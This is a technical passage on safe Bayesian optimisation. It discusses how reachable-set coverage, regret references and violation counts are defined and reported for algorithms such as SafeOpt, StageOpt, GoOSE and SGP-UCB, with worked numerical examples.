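Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm that learns f only to within ε can establish the safety of a decision outside R̄_ε(S0). The case with L = 1 and ε = 0.25 shows why. Let g be a second function that equals f − 0.25 on decisions 0–5 and falls by 1 per decision beyond decision 5. Its value is 0.85 at decision 5 and −0.15 at decision 6.

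This function obeys the Lipschitz limit and stays within 0.25 of f throughout the reachable set. An algorithm that knows those values only to within 0.25 cannot tell whether the true function is f, which makes decision 6 safe, or g, which makes it unsafe. If it certified decision 6 anyway, it would break its guarantee whenever the truth was g. The same argument works in general with

g(x) = max over x′ in R̄_ε(S0) of f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′),

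which is below h at every decision outside the set, because otherwise the operator would have added that decision.

The argument does not rule out learning some values more accurately than ε. An algorithm that measured decision 5 often enough could get past it and go on to decision 9. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) allows for this in its analysis. With high probability, a full exploration ends with a certified set that contains the reachable set for ε and lies inside the one for ε = 0. The argument also assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about the shape of f except L. Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can also certify a decision whose own confidence interval lies above the threshold, and a good kernel may then justify steps that L alone would not.

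### Sampled and certified coverage

Written out, coverage by sampled decisions is

|{x_1, …, x_T} ∩ R̄| / |R̄|,

where R̄ is the chosen reachable set and repeated trials of the same decision count once. The intersection matters because a run can try decisions outside R̄, either by violating the threshold or by learning more accurately than ε. Without it, a run that tried all of decisions 0–9 would score 167% against the six-decision set.

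Certified coverage counts the decisions that the algorithm has certified as safe, whether or not it has sampled them. In the example with L = 1 and no noise, one measurement of decision 2 certifies decisions 0–4, so sampled coverage is 10% and certified coverage is 50%. Measuring decisions 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 in that order certifies all ten safe decisions, although half of them remain untried. SafeOpt's proof concerns certified coverage. It shows that the certified set eventually contains R̄_ε(S0), but SafeOpt skips any certified decision that can neither be the best nor help to expand the set.

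GP-UCB and evolutionary algorithms have no certified set, so only sampled coverage applies to them. An experimenter could later fit a Gaussian process to the algorithm's measurements and compute which decisions it would certify. But the result would depend on the experimenter's choice of β and L, and would not show which decisions the algorithm itself treated as safe.

Bad settings can also make certified coverage misleading, because the certified set may include unsafe decisions. With L = 0.5 in the example, measuring decision 2 certifies everything up to decision 7, and measuring decision 7 then certifies decision 10, which is unsafe. Studies that report certified coverage should therefore also report how many certified decisions are unsafe. Researchers can count these whenever they know f.

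Sampled coverage has a different weakness, because it depends on how finely the experimenter divides the options. It can be compared only between runs on the same grid. A hundred trials can cover at most 16% of a 25 × 25 grid and 4% of a 50 × 50 grid. The finer grid changes certified coverage much less, since one measurement can certify a whole neighbourhood.

### Other definitions of reachability

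With several safety functions, the definition has to specify whether a single decision x′ must prove x safe for all of them. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses an operator that allows a different decision for each safety function. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021), a version of SafeOpt for robots, requires one decision that works for all of them. Suppose L = 1, both thresholds are zero, and x lies one unit from both A and B. The two safety functions equal 2 and 0.5 at A, and 0.5 and 2 at B. The *Stagewise* definition includes x, because A proves it safe for the first function and B for the second. The *GoSafe* definition excludes x, because neither A nor B proves it safe for both.

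More recent work tries to avoid the Lipschitz constant, which users rarely know. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces L·d(x, x′) with ‖f‖·d_k(x, x′), where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm and

d_k(x, x′) = √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′)))

is a distance that depends on the kernel. It is zero for identical decisions and, for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, rises to about 1.41 for decisions that the kernel treats as unrelated. The confidence intervals already require a bound on the norm, so the user has one unknown fewer to supply.

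This can shrink the reachable set drastically. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), neighbours in the eleven-decision example are 0.89 apart. The two well-separated peaks alone make the norm of f at least √(2.6² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.9. Moving to a neighbouring decision therefore requires a value of at least 3.9 × 0.89 ≈ 3.5. No decision is worth more than 2.9, so the reachable set is decision 2 alone, and the run that tried decisions 1–4 has full coverage of it. A longer length scale brings neighbours closer together but tends to raise the norm. The norm bound has to hold for every function of that roughness, so it allows for much steeper drops than this f contains.

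*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines reachability through the Gaussian process itself. One step adds a decision only if the Gaussian process would certify it under every possible dataset that leaves the confidence intervals correct everywhere and no wider than ±ε on S. As before, repeating the step gives the reachable set. This definition can use everything the kernel implies, including what several measurements show jointly, whereas the Lipschitz rule extrapolates from one measurement at a time.

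This set is hard to use for evaluation because an experimenter would have to consider infinitely many datasets, so the simple loop over decisions from the example cannot find it. The set also changes with β and the kernel, so algorithms with different settings have different targets. It is used mainly in theory. The scenario-programming paper notes that the usual shortcut of certifying by confidence intervals alone loses SafeOpt's exploration guarantee. Bottero and colleagues give an exploration guarantee for their own algorithm. On a finite set of decisions, it eventually certifies all of the reachable set, as they define it, with probability at least 1 − δ.

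One of their experiments contains a narrow passage like decision 5. A local optimum lies on one side of the starting point and a better one on the other, beyond a stretch where the function comes very close to the threshold. Over 50 random seeds, SafeOpt took longer to get through that stretch when L was too low or too high. Their algorithm, which uses no L, got through by choosing measurements that revealed the most about whether other decisions were safe.

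### StageOpt and the growth of the safe region

StageOpt, from the 2018 paper by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, separates exploration from optimisation, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two in every round. In the first stage, StageOpt measures only possible expanders, always choosing the one with the widest interval. In the second, it runs GP-UCB inside the certified set.

In simulation, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on a 25 × 25 grid, using separate functions for reward and safety. For each setting, they drew 30 combinations of functions and started each algorithm from 10 random safe decisions per combination, giving 300 runs of 100 rounds per algorithm. StageOpt's first stage ended when the certified set had not grown for 10 rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. StageOpt expanded its certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt did and found high-reward decisions sooner. The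 published curves omit the first 40 rounds, in which the two algorithms' certified sets grew similarly.

Those curves show how many of the 625 grid points were certified. The count is roughly 50 to 80 with one safety function and around 30 with three. These counts show which algorithm expanded further, but not whether either had nearly finished, because 80 points could be almost all of the reachable set or half of it. The experimenters generated the functions themselves, so they could have computed the reachable set and reported what share of it each algorithm certified.

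In a clinical test, nobody knows the true set. StageOpt chose patterns of spinal cord stimulation for one tetraplegic patient, who performed 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. It sampled no unsafe patterns, and the physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, a curve fitted to its results rose above the physicians' best choice.

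The paper's introduction also claims that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians. The reported results do not support this, because they compare only how well the chosen patterns worked and do not measure the region the physicians had explored. The evidence for full coverage is the physicians' judgement and the fact that the certified set stopped growing. But a certified set also stops growing when the algorithm gets stuck, as it does at decision 5 in the example, with four safe decisions still ahead. The comparison of how well the patterns worked is better supported, though it uses data from only one patient and assumes that the patient's response to stimulation did not improve over the ten weeks.

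### Whether high coverage is worth having

Turchetta and colleagues argue that SafeOpt and StageOpt waste measurements by trying to learn the whole safe set. In one of their illustrations, StageOpt keeps sampling decisions near the threshold although it already knows that the maximum is safe. Their alternative, GoOSE, adds a safety layer to any ordinary optimiser, such as GP-UCB. It keeps a pessimistic set, which contains the decisions it has certified, and an optimistic set, which contains every decision it might still be able to certify, and works as follows:

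1. The optimiser suggests a decision from the optimistic set.
2. If the decision is already certified, GoOSE tries it.
3. If not, GoOSE measures certified decisions that could help to prove the suggestion safe, giving priority to those that lead towards it.
4. Once it has certified the suggestion, it tries it. If it finds that it cannot certify the suggestion at accuracy ε, it removes it from the optimistic set and asks for another.

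If the optimiser suggests decision 7 in the eleven-decision example, GoOSE tries decisions 4, 5 and 6 in turn and does not need to try 0 or 1. In the worst case, when the optimiser keeps suggesting decisions in new regions, GoOSE still explores the whole reachable set.

To test this on safe optimisation, Turchetta and colleagues sampled 40 one-dimensional functions with 200 decisions each and 10 two-dimensional functions on a 25 × 25 grid. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, where more of the boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. The scoring somewhat favours GoOSE because the same function defined both reward and safety. Decisions near the safety threshold therefore had low rewards, and averaging regret over all rounds penalises each trial there, even if it later leads to a better decision.

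GoOSE's largest measured gains come from navigation. In 800 simulated grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 squares, an agent had to find a safe path to a given target. GoOSE needed 40% as many samples to find a first path as an algorithm that explored the safe area without regard to the target. On terrain maps of 16 Martian sites, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes, it needed 30% as many samples as that algorithm, and its exploration cost was 12.7% as high. The gains may be smaller in optimisation, because the agent in these problems is given the target's location, whereas an optimiser has to estimate where the best decision lies.

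Bottero and colleagues agree that learning the whole reachable set is often unnecessary, because the optimum may be far from the set's boundary. Their algorithm therefore expands the certified set and searches for the optimum at the same time.

Low coverage can mean either that a run was efficient or that it got stuck. The run that tried decisions 1–4 fits either description, depending on the reachable set used. It missed only decisions 0 and 5 from the six-decision set, and their values, 1.2 and 1.1, are no better than the best it found. With the ten-decision set, however, the best decision is among those it missed. Telling the two cases apart requires the gap between the best value found and the best reachable value.

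High coverage is valuable in itself when the goal is to find the safe region. Bottero and colleagues, for example, sought all the controller settings that kept a simulated pendulum's speed below a limit. Their algorithm eventually certified almost the entire true safe set. A clinician who wants to know a patient's full range of tolerable settings has a similar aim.

### Safe regions that no safe step connects

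Full coverage does not guarantee a good result either. Suppose the example continues past decision 10 with values of 0.8, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8 for decisions 11 to 14. Decision 14 is now the best, but a run that starts from decision 2 can never reach it under the Lipschitz rule, even without noise. To cross decision 10, the run would need a decision on the near side with a value high enough to prove that one on the far side is safe. Because decision 10 is closer, that value would also prove decision 10 safe, but decision 10 is unsafe. A run could therefore cover all of decisions 0–9 and still miss the optimum by 0.9.

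Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) prove in *GoSafeOpt* that if the optimum lies outside the set that SafeOpt can reach at the start of a run, continuing the run never makes it reachable.

GoSafe gets around this by intervening during trials, which SafeOpt does not do. A robot's controller does not usually cause damage at once, so a supervisor can watch the robot's state and switch to a backup controller before anything breaks. GoSafe first explores the initial safe region as SafeOpt does. It then learns which states its known controllers can recover from, and finally tries controllers that it has not certified, with a backup ready. Its reachability operator adds any controller that can complete a trial without the robot's state touching the boundary of the safe set. The reachable set therefore depends on the equipment as well as on f. If a patient could have a seizure as soon as the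 current is switched on, there may be no time to intervene, and the original definition applies.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller settings on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep a pole upright. GoSafe began its global search after 20 rounds of SafeOpt-style search and 100 rounds spent learning where recovery was possible. It found a second safe region with a slightly better optimum, and the pole never fell. Expected improvement with constraints, a method that avoids likely violations but permits them, found a similar optimum in only 28 and 18 rounds in two runs, with 10 and 7 failures. Reaching the second region safely therefore took many more rounds, and the improvement was small.

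The gain was larger when Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt, a successor that can handle more complex robots, on a simulated robot arm with two controller settings. In 20 runs of 200 rounds, SafeOpt stayed in its starting region and hardly improved on its initial controller, because the starting set already contained a near-optimal controller for that region. GoSafeOpt crossed to another region and came within 0.007 of the best value. It was safe in 99.9% of trials on average, against 100% for SafeOpt. Sukhija and colleagues attribute the failures to the local search that both algorithms share, and expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

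A study can reveal such cases by reporting the share of all safe decisions that is reachable, alongside coverage. In the original eleven-decision example, this share is 100%, 60% or 40% for the three choices of L and ε. Adding the four extra decisions lowers the 100% to 71% (10 out of 14). Computing the share requires knowing the true safe set. Sukhija and colleagues estimated this set by trying a grid of safe and unsafe settings, which they could do only in simulation.

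## Regret when some decisions are off limits

Coverage counts the decisions a run has tried without regard to their value, whereas regret measures how far they fall short of a reference optimum. If f* is the value of that optimum, then after t rounds

simple regret: r_t = f* − max(f(x_1), …, f(x_t))

cumulative regret: R_t = (f* − f(x_1)) + … + (f* − f(x_t)).

One good trial lowers simple regret for the rest of the run, whereas cumulative regret adds up the regret from every trial. Some studies replace the maximum in the first formula with the value of the algorithm's recommended decision. The two can differ because an algorithm may try the best decision without recognising it when measurements are noisy. SafeOpt's theorem is about the recommended decision, but regret in its published experiment is based on the best decision tried, which is a slightly more generous measure.

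### Three reference optima

The reference f* can be the value of the best decision overall, the best safe decision or the best safely reachable decision. If one function measures both reward and safety, as in the original SafeOpt problem, the first two are the same, because the decision with the highest reward also has the largest safety margin. If separate functions measure reward and safety, all three can differ.

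Suppose the fifteen values from the end of the last section are safety values, the run again starts from decision 2 with L = 1, and a separate function gives the rewards. Decision 10 has the highest reward, 10, but is unsafe. Decision 14 has a reward of 8 and is safe, but no chain of safe steps leads to it. Decision 7 has a reward of 6 and is reachable if ε = 0. Decision 5 has a reward of 5 and is the best decision reachable with ε = 0.25. A run of five rounds tries decisions with rewards of 3, 4, 2, 5 and 5.

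| Reference optimum | Value | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decision overall | 10 | 5 | 31 |
| Best safe decision | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Best reachable decision, ε = 0 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Best reachable decision, ε = 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The simple regret of 5 in the first row has three parts. The algorithm lost 2 by obeying the safety threshold, 2 because no safe path led to decision 14, and 1 because it had not yet found decision 7. Only the last part reflects how well it searched. The second part depends on the starting set and on what the algorithm may assume about the safety function.

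Sui and colleagues chose the reachable optimum because no safe algorithm can be expected to find the global one. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) object that this reference changes with the starting set. They use the best decision whose safety value is at least h + ε, whether or not the algorithm can reach it safely. This reference is the same for every run on a given function, but an algorithm can incur regret for missing a decision it had no safe way to reach.

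When two algorithms are run on the same functions and starting points, changing the reference shifts their average regrets by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, but the difference between them can look larger or smaller. Suppose the best decision overall is worth 10, the best reachable decision is worth 6, and two runs find decisions worth 5 and 4. Their simple regrets are 5 and 6 against the best decision overall, so the first is a sixth lower. They are 1 and 2 against the best reachable decision, so the first is half the second.

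The reference also determines whether an algorithm can be "no-regret", meaning that its average regret per round, R_T/T, tends to zero as the horizon T grows. In the example, a safe algorithm that cannot get beyond decision 9 loses at least 4 per round compared with the best decision overall, so it can never be no-regret when that decision is the reference.

### SafeOpt's synthetic experiment

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on functions that matched its assumptions. They drew 100 functions, defined on a 50 × 50 grid over a square, from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, the kind used in the one-contact example. For each function, they picked 100 random decisions above the threshold and used each one as the starting set of a separate run. Each algorithm had 10,000 runs of 100 rounds, but on only 100 different functions. The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constant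 from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same process.

They plotted

r_t = f*_0 − max(f(x_1), …, f(x_t)),

where f*_0 is the best value in the reachable set for ε = 0, and averaged it over all functions and starting points. They call this "a notion of regret". It is simple regret, so it does not show what the trials along the way cost.

SafeOpt had lower average regret than Safe-UCB, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. Both algorithms very rarely sampled values below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so more often.

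GP-UCB's average regret was negative, so it must have found safe decisions outside the reachable set that were better than any inside it. Unsafe decisions can't produce negative regret here, because the same function measures reward and safety. A run has negative regret only if it finds a value above f*_0, the best reachable value, and any decision worth that much is above the safety threshold. In the fifteen-decision example with a single function, the best reachable value is 2.9 and decision 14 is worth 3.8, so a run that tries decision 14 has a regret of −0.9. The run may have made several unsafe choices before trying decision 14, but simple regret does not record them.

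When the objective and safety functions are separate, negative regret is ambiguous. In the table's example, a run that tries decision 10 has a simple regret of 6 − 10 = −4 against the reachable optimum, and this time the gain comes from an unsafe choice. Taking the maximum over only the safe trials removes the ambiguity.

SafeOpt's own regret curve also depends on the reference. Its theorem guarantees a recommendation within ε of the best value reachable at accuracy ε, but the experiment measures regret against the best value reachable at ε = 0, which can be higher. In the original eleven-decision example, the best value is 2.9 for ε = 0 and 2.6 for ε = 0.25, so a run could meet the theorem's target and still show a regret of 0.3 or more.

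Each of the 100 random starting points for a function has its own reachable set and therefore its own reference for regret. If no other point can be certified safe from a starting point, every safe algorithm has zero regret there from the first round. Including these runs lowers the average regret of both SafeOpt and Safe-UCB and makes the two look more alike than they are in runs where they can move beyond the starting point.

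### Why cumulative regret is hard to keep low

SafeOpt can reach zero simple regret and still keep sampling poor decisions near the threshold, because they might expand the certified set. Each of those trials adds to cumulative regret. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, identify this as the main difficulty, because expanding the set may require many trials of decisions far from optimal.

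In the eleven-decision example, a run that starts from decision 2, worth 2.6, can reach the optimum of 2.9 at decision 7 only by way of decision 5, worth 1.1. As the last section showed, measuring decision 5 accurately enough can take 36 trials when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each trial adds 1.8 to the regret, for a total of about 65. A run that never leaves decision 2 adds only 0.3 per round, so its cumulative regret is lower until round 216. For a patient with 30 trials, an algorithm that minimises cumulative regret would do better not to explore in that direction.

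Ordinary bandit algorithms do not face this problem to the same extent. GP-UCB tries a poor decision only while its upper bound is high, and each trial lowers that bound. To see how safety changes this, split the regret of round t into two parts, where u_t(x_t) is the upper confidence bound of the decision tried:

f(x*) − f(x_t) = [f(x*) − u_t(x_t)] + [u_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

The second part is at most the width of the confidence interval at x_t, which shrinks with measurement. In GP-UCB, the first part is never positive as long as the confidence intervals contain f. The algorithm chooses the point x_t with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the upper bound at x*, which is at least f(x*). The total regret is therefore at most the sum of the widths, which grows more slowly than T for common kernels.

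A safe algorithm can choose only from its certified set, which may not contain x*. If it has certified decisions 0–4 and there is no uncertainty about their values, the highest upper bound is 2.6, and the first part of the regret is 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 per round. This stays at 0.3 until the algorithm certifies a better decision, however often it measures decision 2. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, call this part the "regret of safety". The algorithms below must all limit it, and each needs an additional assumption to do so.

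### Linear problems and the safety gap

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, is for problems in which the loss and the safety constraint are both linear. A decision is a vector of features x. Its expected loss is μᵀx, where μ is an unknown vector of weights, and it is safe if μᵀBx ≤ c, with B and c known. Because the same weights determine loss and safety, the algorithm can learn which decisions are safe by measuring losses alone. The decision set is convex and contains the zero vector, which is always safe because c is positive. A known bound on the size of μ also guarantees that a small region around zero is safe.

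The algorithm has two phases:

1. For T′ rounds, it tries random decisions from the region that is certain to be safe.
2. In each later round, it certifies the decisions that are safe for every μ consistent with the data. It then tries the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable such μ.

The regret depends on the safety gap, Δ = c − μᵀBx*, which is the margin by which the best safe decision x* stays within the limit. If Δ is positive, the algorithm can certify x* without knowing the boundary exactly, and a first phase of order (log T)/Δ² is long enough. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the length of this phase. After it, the regret of safety disappears and cumulative regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for linear bandits without safety constraints.

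If Δ is zero, x* lies on the boundary and the algorithm may never certify it, only decisions increasingly close to it. Exploring for T′ rounds adds regret proportional to T′ and leaves an error of order 1/√T′ in each remaining round. Total regret is therefore of order T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). With a million rounds and all constants set to 1, exploring for 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, compared with 1,000 if regret were √T.

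When the decision set is convex, Δ can be positive, and the faster √T bound can apply, only if the best safe decision, x*, is also the best overall. Suppose instead that Δ is positive but some unsafe decision has a lower loss than x*. Because the set is convex and the loss is linear, a small step from x* towards that decision would also lower the loss. The positive gap means that a small enough step would still be safe, so x* could not have been the best safe decision. Only the slower bound therefore covers problems in which the safety constraint rules out a better decision. This argument does not apply to a finite list of decisions, which Amani and colleagues used when they simulated a positive gap.

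The user needs to know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to set the right length for the first phase. The paper therefore includes a heuristic, GSLUCB, that estimates a lower bound during the run and stops exploring once the phase is long enough for that estimate. In simulation, GSLUCB improved on the version of Safe-LUCB that assumes Δ is zero. In another simulation, leaving out pure exploration led to much higher regret.

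Pacchiano and colleagues' LC-LUCB algorithm avoids the separate exploration phase. It receives separate observations of reward and cost, which have different unknown weights, and is given a safe action with reward r_0 and cost c_0, where c_0 is below the limit τ. It scales the confidence intervals for reward by a factor a_r, which is larger than the factor a_c used for cost. The extra optimism about reward compensates for the possibility that the certified set excludes the best safe action.

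The proof compares the missing action x* with a blend of x* and the known safe action x_0. Their problem requires every point on the line between x_0 and any available action to be available too. Moving from x* towards x_0 therefore eventually gives an action that the algorithm has certified. The blend has less reward than x*, but the loss is small when the algorithm's uncertainty about cost is small. Widening the reward intervals enough covers this loss, so the highest upper bound in the certified set is again at least the true value of x*. The condition is

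(1 + a_c)(1 − r_0) ≤ (τ − c_0)(a_r − 1).

With r_0 = 0.4, c_0 = 0.2, τ = 0.5 and a_c = 1, a_r must be at least 5. If c_0 is 0.4 instead, a_r must be at least 13. The regret bound is of order (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0))·d√T, where d is the number of features, so this change raises the bracketed factor from 3 to 7. Pacchiano and colleagues use "safety gap" for τ − c_0, the margin of the known safe action, while the 2019 paper uses it for Δ, the margin of the best action. LC-LUCB achieves the √T rate even when the best action is on the boundary, but this result carries over automatically to the Safe-LUCB problem only in special cases, such as a convex decision set with B equal to the identity matrix.

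### SGP-UCB and the size of the starting set

Amani and colleagues (2020) extend the two-phase approach to Gaussian processes, with separate functions f for reward and g for safety. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, first tries random decisions from the safe starting set for T′ rounds. It then runs GP-UCB on the decisions whose lower confidence bound for g is at least h.

Their reference optimum, the best decision with g(x) ≥ h + ε, has a positive safety gap by definition. When the posterior standard deviation of g at that decision falls to ε/(2√β), its whole confidence interval lies above h, so the algorithm certifies it. Regret from then on is the same as for ordinary GP-UCB, and the total is at most

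B·T′ + √(C·T·β_T·γ_T),

where B bounds the regret of a single round and C is a constant that depends on the noise. The bound grows more slowly than T if γ_T grows slowly enough, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. Decisions with margins below ε are left out of the reference, so the algorithm is not penalised for missing them, even if one of them is much better.

The main condition is that random trials in the starting set must reveal enough about g to certify a decision that may be far away. If g is linear in d dimensions, this takes about d suitable starting decisions. If g is a cubic polynomial in two dimensions, it takes ten. For the squared exponential kernel, the number is of order (d + log(T/ε))^d. SafeOpt can start from one safe decision, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best safe one. SGP-UCB has that guarantee only if many suitable safe decisions are already known.

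The first phase can also be impractically long. In their experiments, Amani and colleagues used 100 decisions, 500 rounds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. With these values, the theorem for the squared exponential kernel requires more than 70,000 rounds of exploration. They instead ended the phase when the certified set had not grown for at least 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most.

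The comparison used average regret per round over 30 simulated problems. With a large starting set, SGP-UCB beat both StageOpt and the version of SafeOpt for separate reward and safety functions. With a small starting set, SGP-UCB performed poorly because its random trials did not reveal enough to expand the certified set. With an intermediate starting set, StageOpt did comparatively well. A version of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret in every case.

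The result for the large starting set partly reflects the choice of reference optimum. SafeOpt and StageOpt certified decisions with the Lipschitz rule, and their reachable sets did not contain the reference optimum, so they could not avoid some of their regret. SGP-UCB certified decisions directly from its confidence intervals. Amani and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with SafeOpt and StageOpt did this too. Doing so here would probably have let both algorithms expand their safe sets further.

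### Safety that depends on one dial

Losalka and Scarlett use a different assumption, which suits many dosing problems. Each decision has two parts, s and x, and is now safe if g(s, x) ≤ h. They assume that g rises with s. In a trial of two drugs, for example, s could be the dose of the first drug, x the dose of the second and g the toxicity. The reward f, here the efficacy, can rise and fall freely.

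Another assumption is that s = 0 is safe for every x. Since toxicity rises with s, the safe doses for each x then form an unbroken range starting at zero, and no unsafe dose lies between the starting point and the optimum. Regret can therefore be measured against the best safe decision. The assumption is demanding in a trial of two drugs, because every available dose of the second drug has to be safe on its own.

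M-SafeOpt reduces wasteful exploration in two ways. It drops a value of x if, even on the most optimistic estimate, no dose that could still be safe would give better efficacy than an already certified decision guarantees. For the remaining values of x, it raises the dose only where a higher dose might beat the best guaranteed efficacy. Among the remaining candidates, it tries the one with the greatest uncertainty.

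The regret bound has the same form as GP-UCB's, with terms for both f and g, multiplied by 1 + L_f/L_g, where L_f is the fastest rate at which efficacy can rise with s and L_g is the slowest rate at which toxicity can rise. Suppose efficacy rises by at most 2 per unit of dose and toxicity by at least 0.5. If the algorithm is uncertain about toxicity by 0.1, the highest safe dose can be at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 above the certified one, and moving up to it could add at most 0.4 to efficacy. A trial at the edge of the certified range can therefore be much worse than the optimum only while uncertainty is large, and each such trial reduces that uncertainty. If toxicity were almost flat near the limit, even a small uncertainty could leave a wide range of safe doses uncertified. Losalka and Scarlett argue that limits of this kind are unavoidable in general.

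An earlier algorithm, M-SafeUCB (2023), applies when one function measures both reward and safety and rises with s. It always looks for the highest safe s, so it is not suitable when efficacy peaks at a moderate dose.

A trial may also need to find the best dose for every group of patients, in which case x describes the group. Losalka and Scarlett use two measures for this. The first compares each dose given with the best safe dose for the same group. An algorithm could do well on this measure by treating only one group, so the second takes the algorithm's current best guess for every group and records the largest gap between a guess and the best safe dose. The first measure is still needed because the second doesn't count poor doses given during the trial.

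In a simulated trial of two drugs and on a harder two-dimensional test function, M-SafeOpt's average regret per round fell steadily and it tried no unsafe decisions. The version of SafeOpt for separate functions kept exploring near the boundary, and a purely exploratory algorithm kept exploring the whole safe region, so their cumulative regret stayed higher. Both competitors did well on the measure that scores only the best guess for each group. The comparison on cumulative regret favours M-SafeOpt because neither competitor was designed to minimise it. A user could also switch SafeOpt to its recommended decision after enough exploration, as Amani and colleagues did in their experiments.

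### Trading regret against violations

All these algorithms learn about untried decisions from related ones. Without such a relationship, an algorithm can't both avoid violations and keep regret low. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that in a plain multi-armed bandit, trying the known safe option reveals nothing about the others. An algorithm that must be safe with high probability in every round can therefore never try the others, and if one of them is better, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

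A weaker constraint, which limits only the expected cost, makes learning possible. If the known option costs 0.2, the limit is 0.5 and no option costs more than 1, the algorithm can choose an unknown option with probability 0.375 and the known option otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. Regret can grow like √T under this constraint, but any trial of the unknown option may be unsafe.

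*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proves that some violations are unavoidable in a reinforcement learning problem, where each action also changes the state in which the next choice takes place. Some of the S possible states are unsafe, and the algorithm doesn't know which ones, or any action that is sure to be safe. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most T/24 on every such problem, then its violations, measured by the expected summed shortfall, are of order √(ST) or more on at least one of them.

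A simplified bandit example shows where the square root comes from. A known safe option is worth 0.5, and a second option is worth 1. The second option's safety value is exactly at the threshold in case A, so it is safe, and 0.01 below the threshold in case B, so it is unsafe. Each safety measurement has noise with standard deviation 1, and the run lasts 10,000 rounds.

Suppose the algorithm keeps regret low in case A by choosing the second option in 90% of rounds. Even after 10,000 measurements, the average has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the difference between the two cases, so the algorithm cannot reliably tell them apart. A standard calculation shows that it can choose the second option at most about 38 percentage points less often in case B. It must still choose that option in about half of the rounds, and the shortfalls add up to roughly 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. In a longer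 run of T rounds, the same argument with a smaller shortfall of 1/√T gives an unavoidable total of about √T/2, but about T/2 violations. A bound on summed shortfall can therefore look reassuring even if half of all choices are unsafe.

The second lower bound of Xiong and colleagues shows that keeping violations low can force high regret. For any α between 0 and 1, they construct a set of problems with regret of order T^((1−α)/2) when there is no safety constraint. With the constraint, any algorithm whose expected violations are of order T^(1−α) has regret of order √T or more on at least one problem in the set. For α = 0.5 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, regret rises from about 10 to about 100.

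These bounds are consistent with the results for Safe-LUCB and SGP-UCB, because those algorithms start with known safe decisions and can infer the safety of others from them. The bounds also describe the hardest cases, in which unsafe options are barely unsafe. With noise of standard deviation 1, detecting a shortfall of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 trials, for a total shortfall of about 10. Detecting a shortfall of 0.01 takes around 10,000 trials, for a total of about 100. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues prove that their own algorithm's total violation stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors, if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount.

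## How much is explored before the first unsafe choice

Neither simple regret nor coverage measures unsafe choices. A run can find the optimum and sample the whole safely reachable set while making a dozen violations. Sui and colleagues therefore stopped each run at its first violation in the two real-data experiments in the SafeOpt paper, and measured how much of the reachable set it had explored. They also showed this figure for runs that continued after a violation.

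### From a known function to a percentage

The measure takes three steps:

1. Compute the safely reachable set R̄ from the known function and the run's starting set.
2. Run the algorithm until its first violation, or until the horizon T if it makes none.
3. Count the different members of R̄ that the run has tried, and divide by the size of R̄.

Let τ be the round of the first violation, or T + 1 if there is none. The two versions are then

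stop: |{x_1, …, x_{τ−1}} ∩ R̄| / |R̄|

non-stop: |{x_1, …, x_T} ∩ R̄| / |R̄|.

The non-stop version is ordinary sampled coverage. A stopped run is the beginning of the full run, so one simulation gives both figures, and the stop figure can never be higher than the non-stop figure.

In the original eleven-decision example, runs start from decision 2 and only decision 10 is unsafe. Suppose a bold algorithm tries decisions 2, 5, 7, 10, 8, 6, 4, 9, 1 and 3 in that order, while a cautious one tries 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 6. The bold run's only violation is in round 4. The table shows both runs' scores against the three reachable sets computed earlier.

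| Reachable set | Bold run, stop | Bold run, non-stop | Cautious run, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 (L = 1, ε = 0) | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| 0–5 (L = 1, ε = 0.25) | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| 1–4 (L = 2, ε = 0) | 25% | 100% | 75% |

The bold run loses if it has to stop at its violation and wins if it may continue. This holds for all three sets, but the cautious run's lead in the stop version ranges from 20 percentage points to 50. Besides L and ε, a report has to settle these points:

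- The horizon caps the score, because T rounds can cover at most T decisions. If 1,000 decisions are reachable, no run of 300 rounds can score above 30%.
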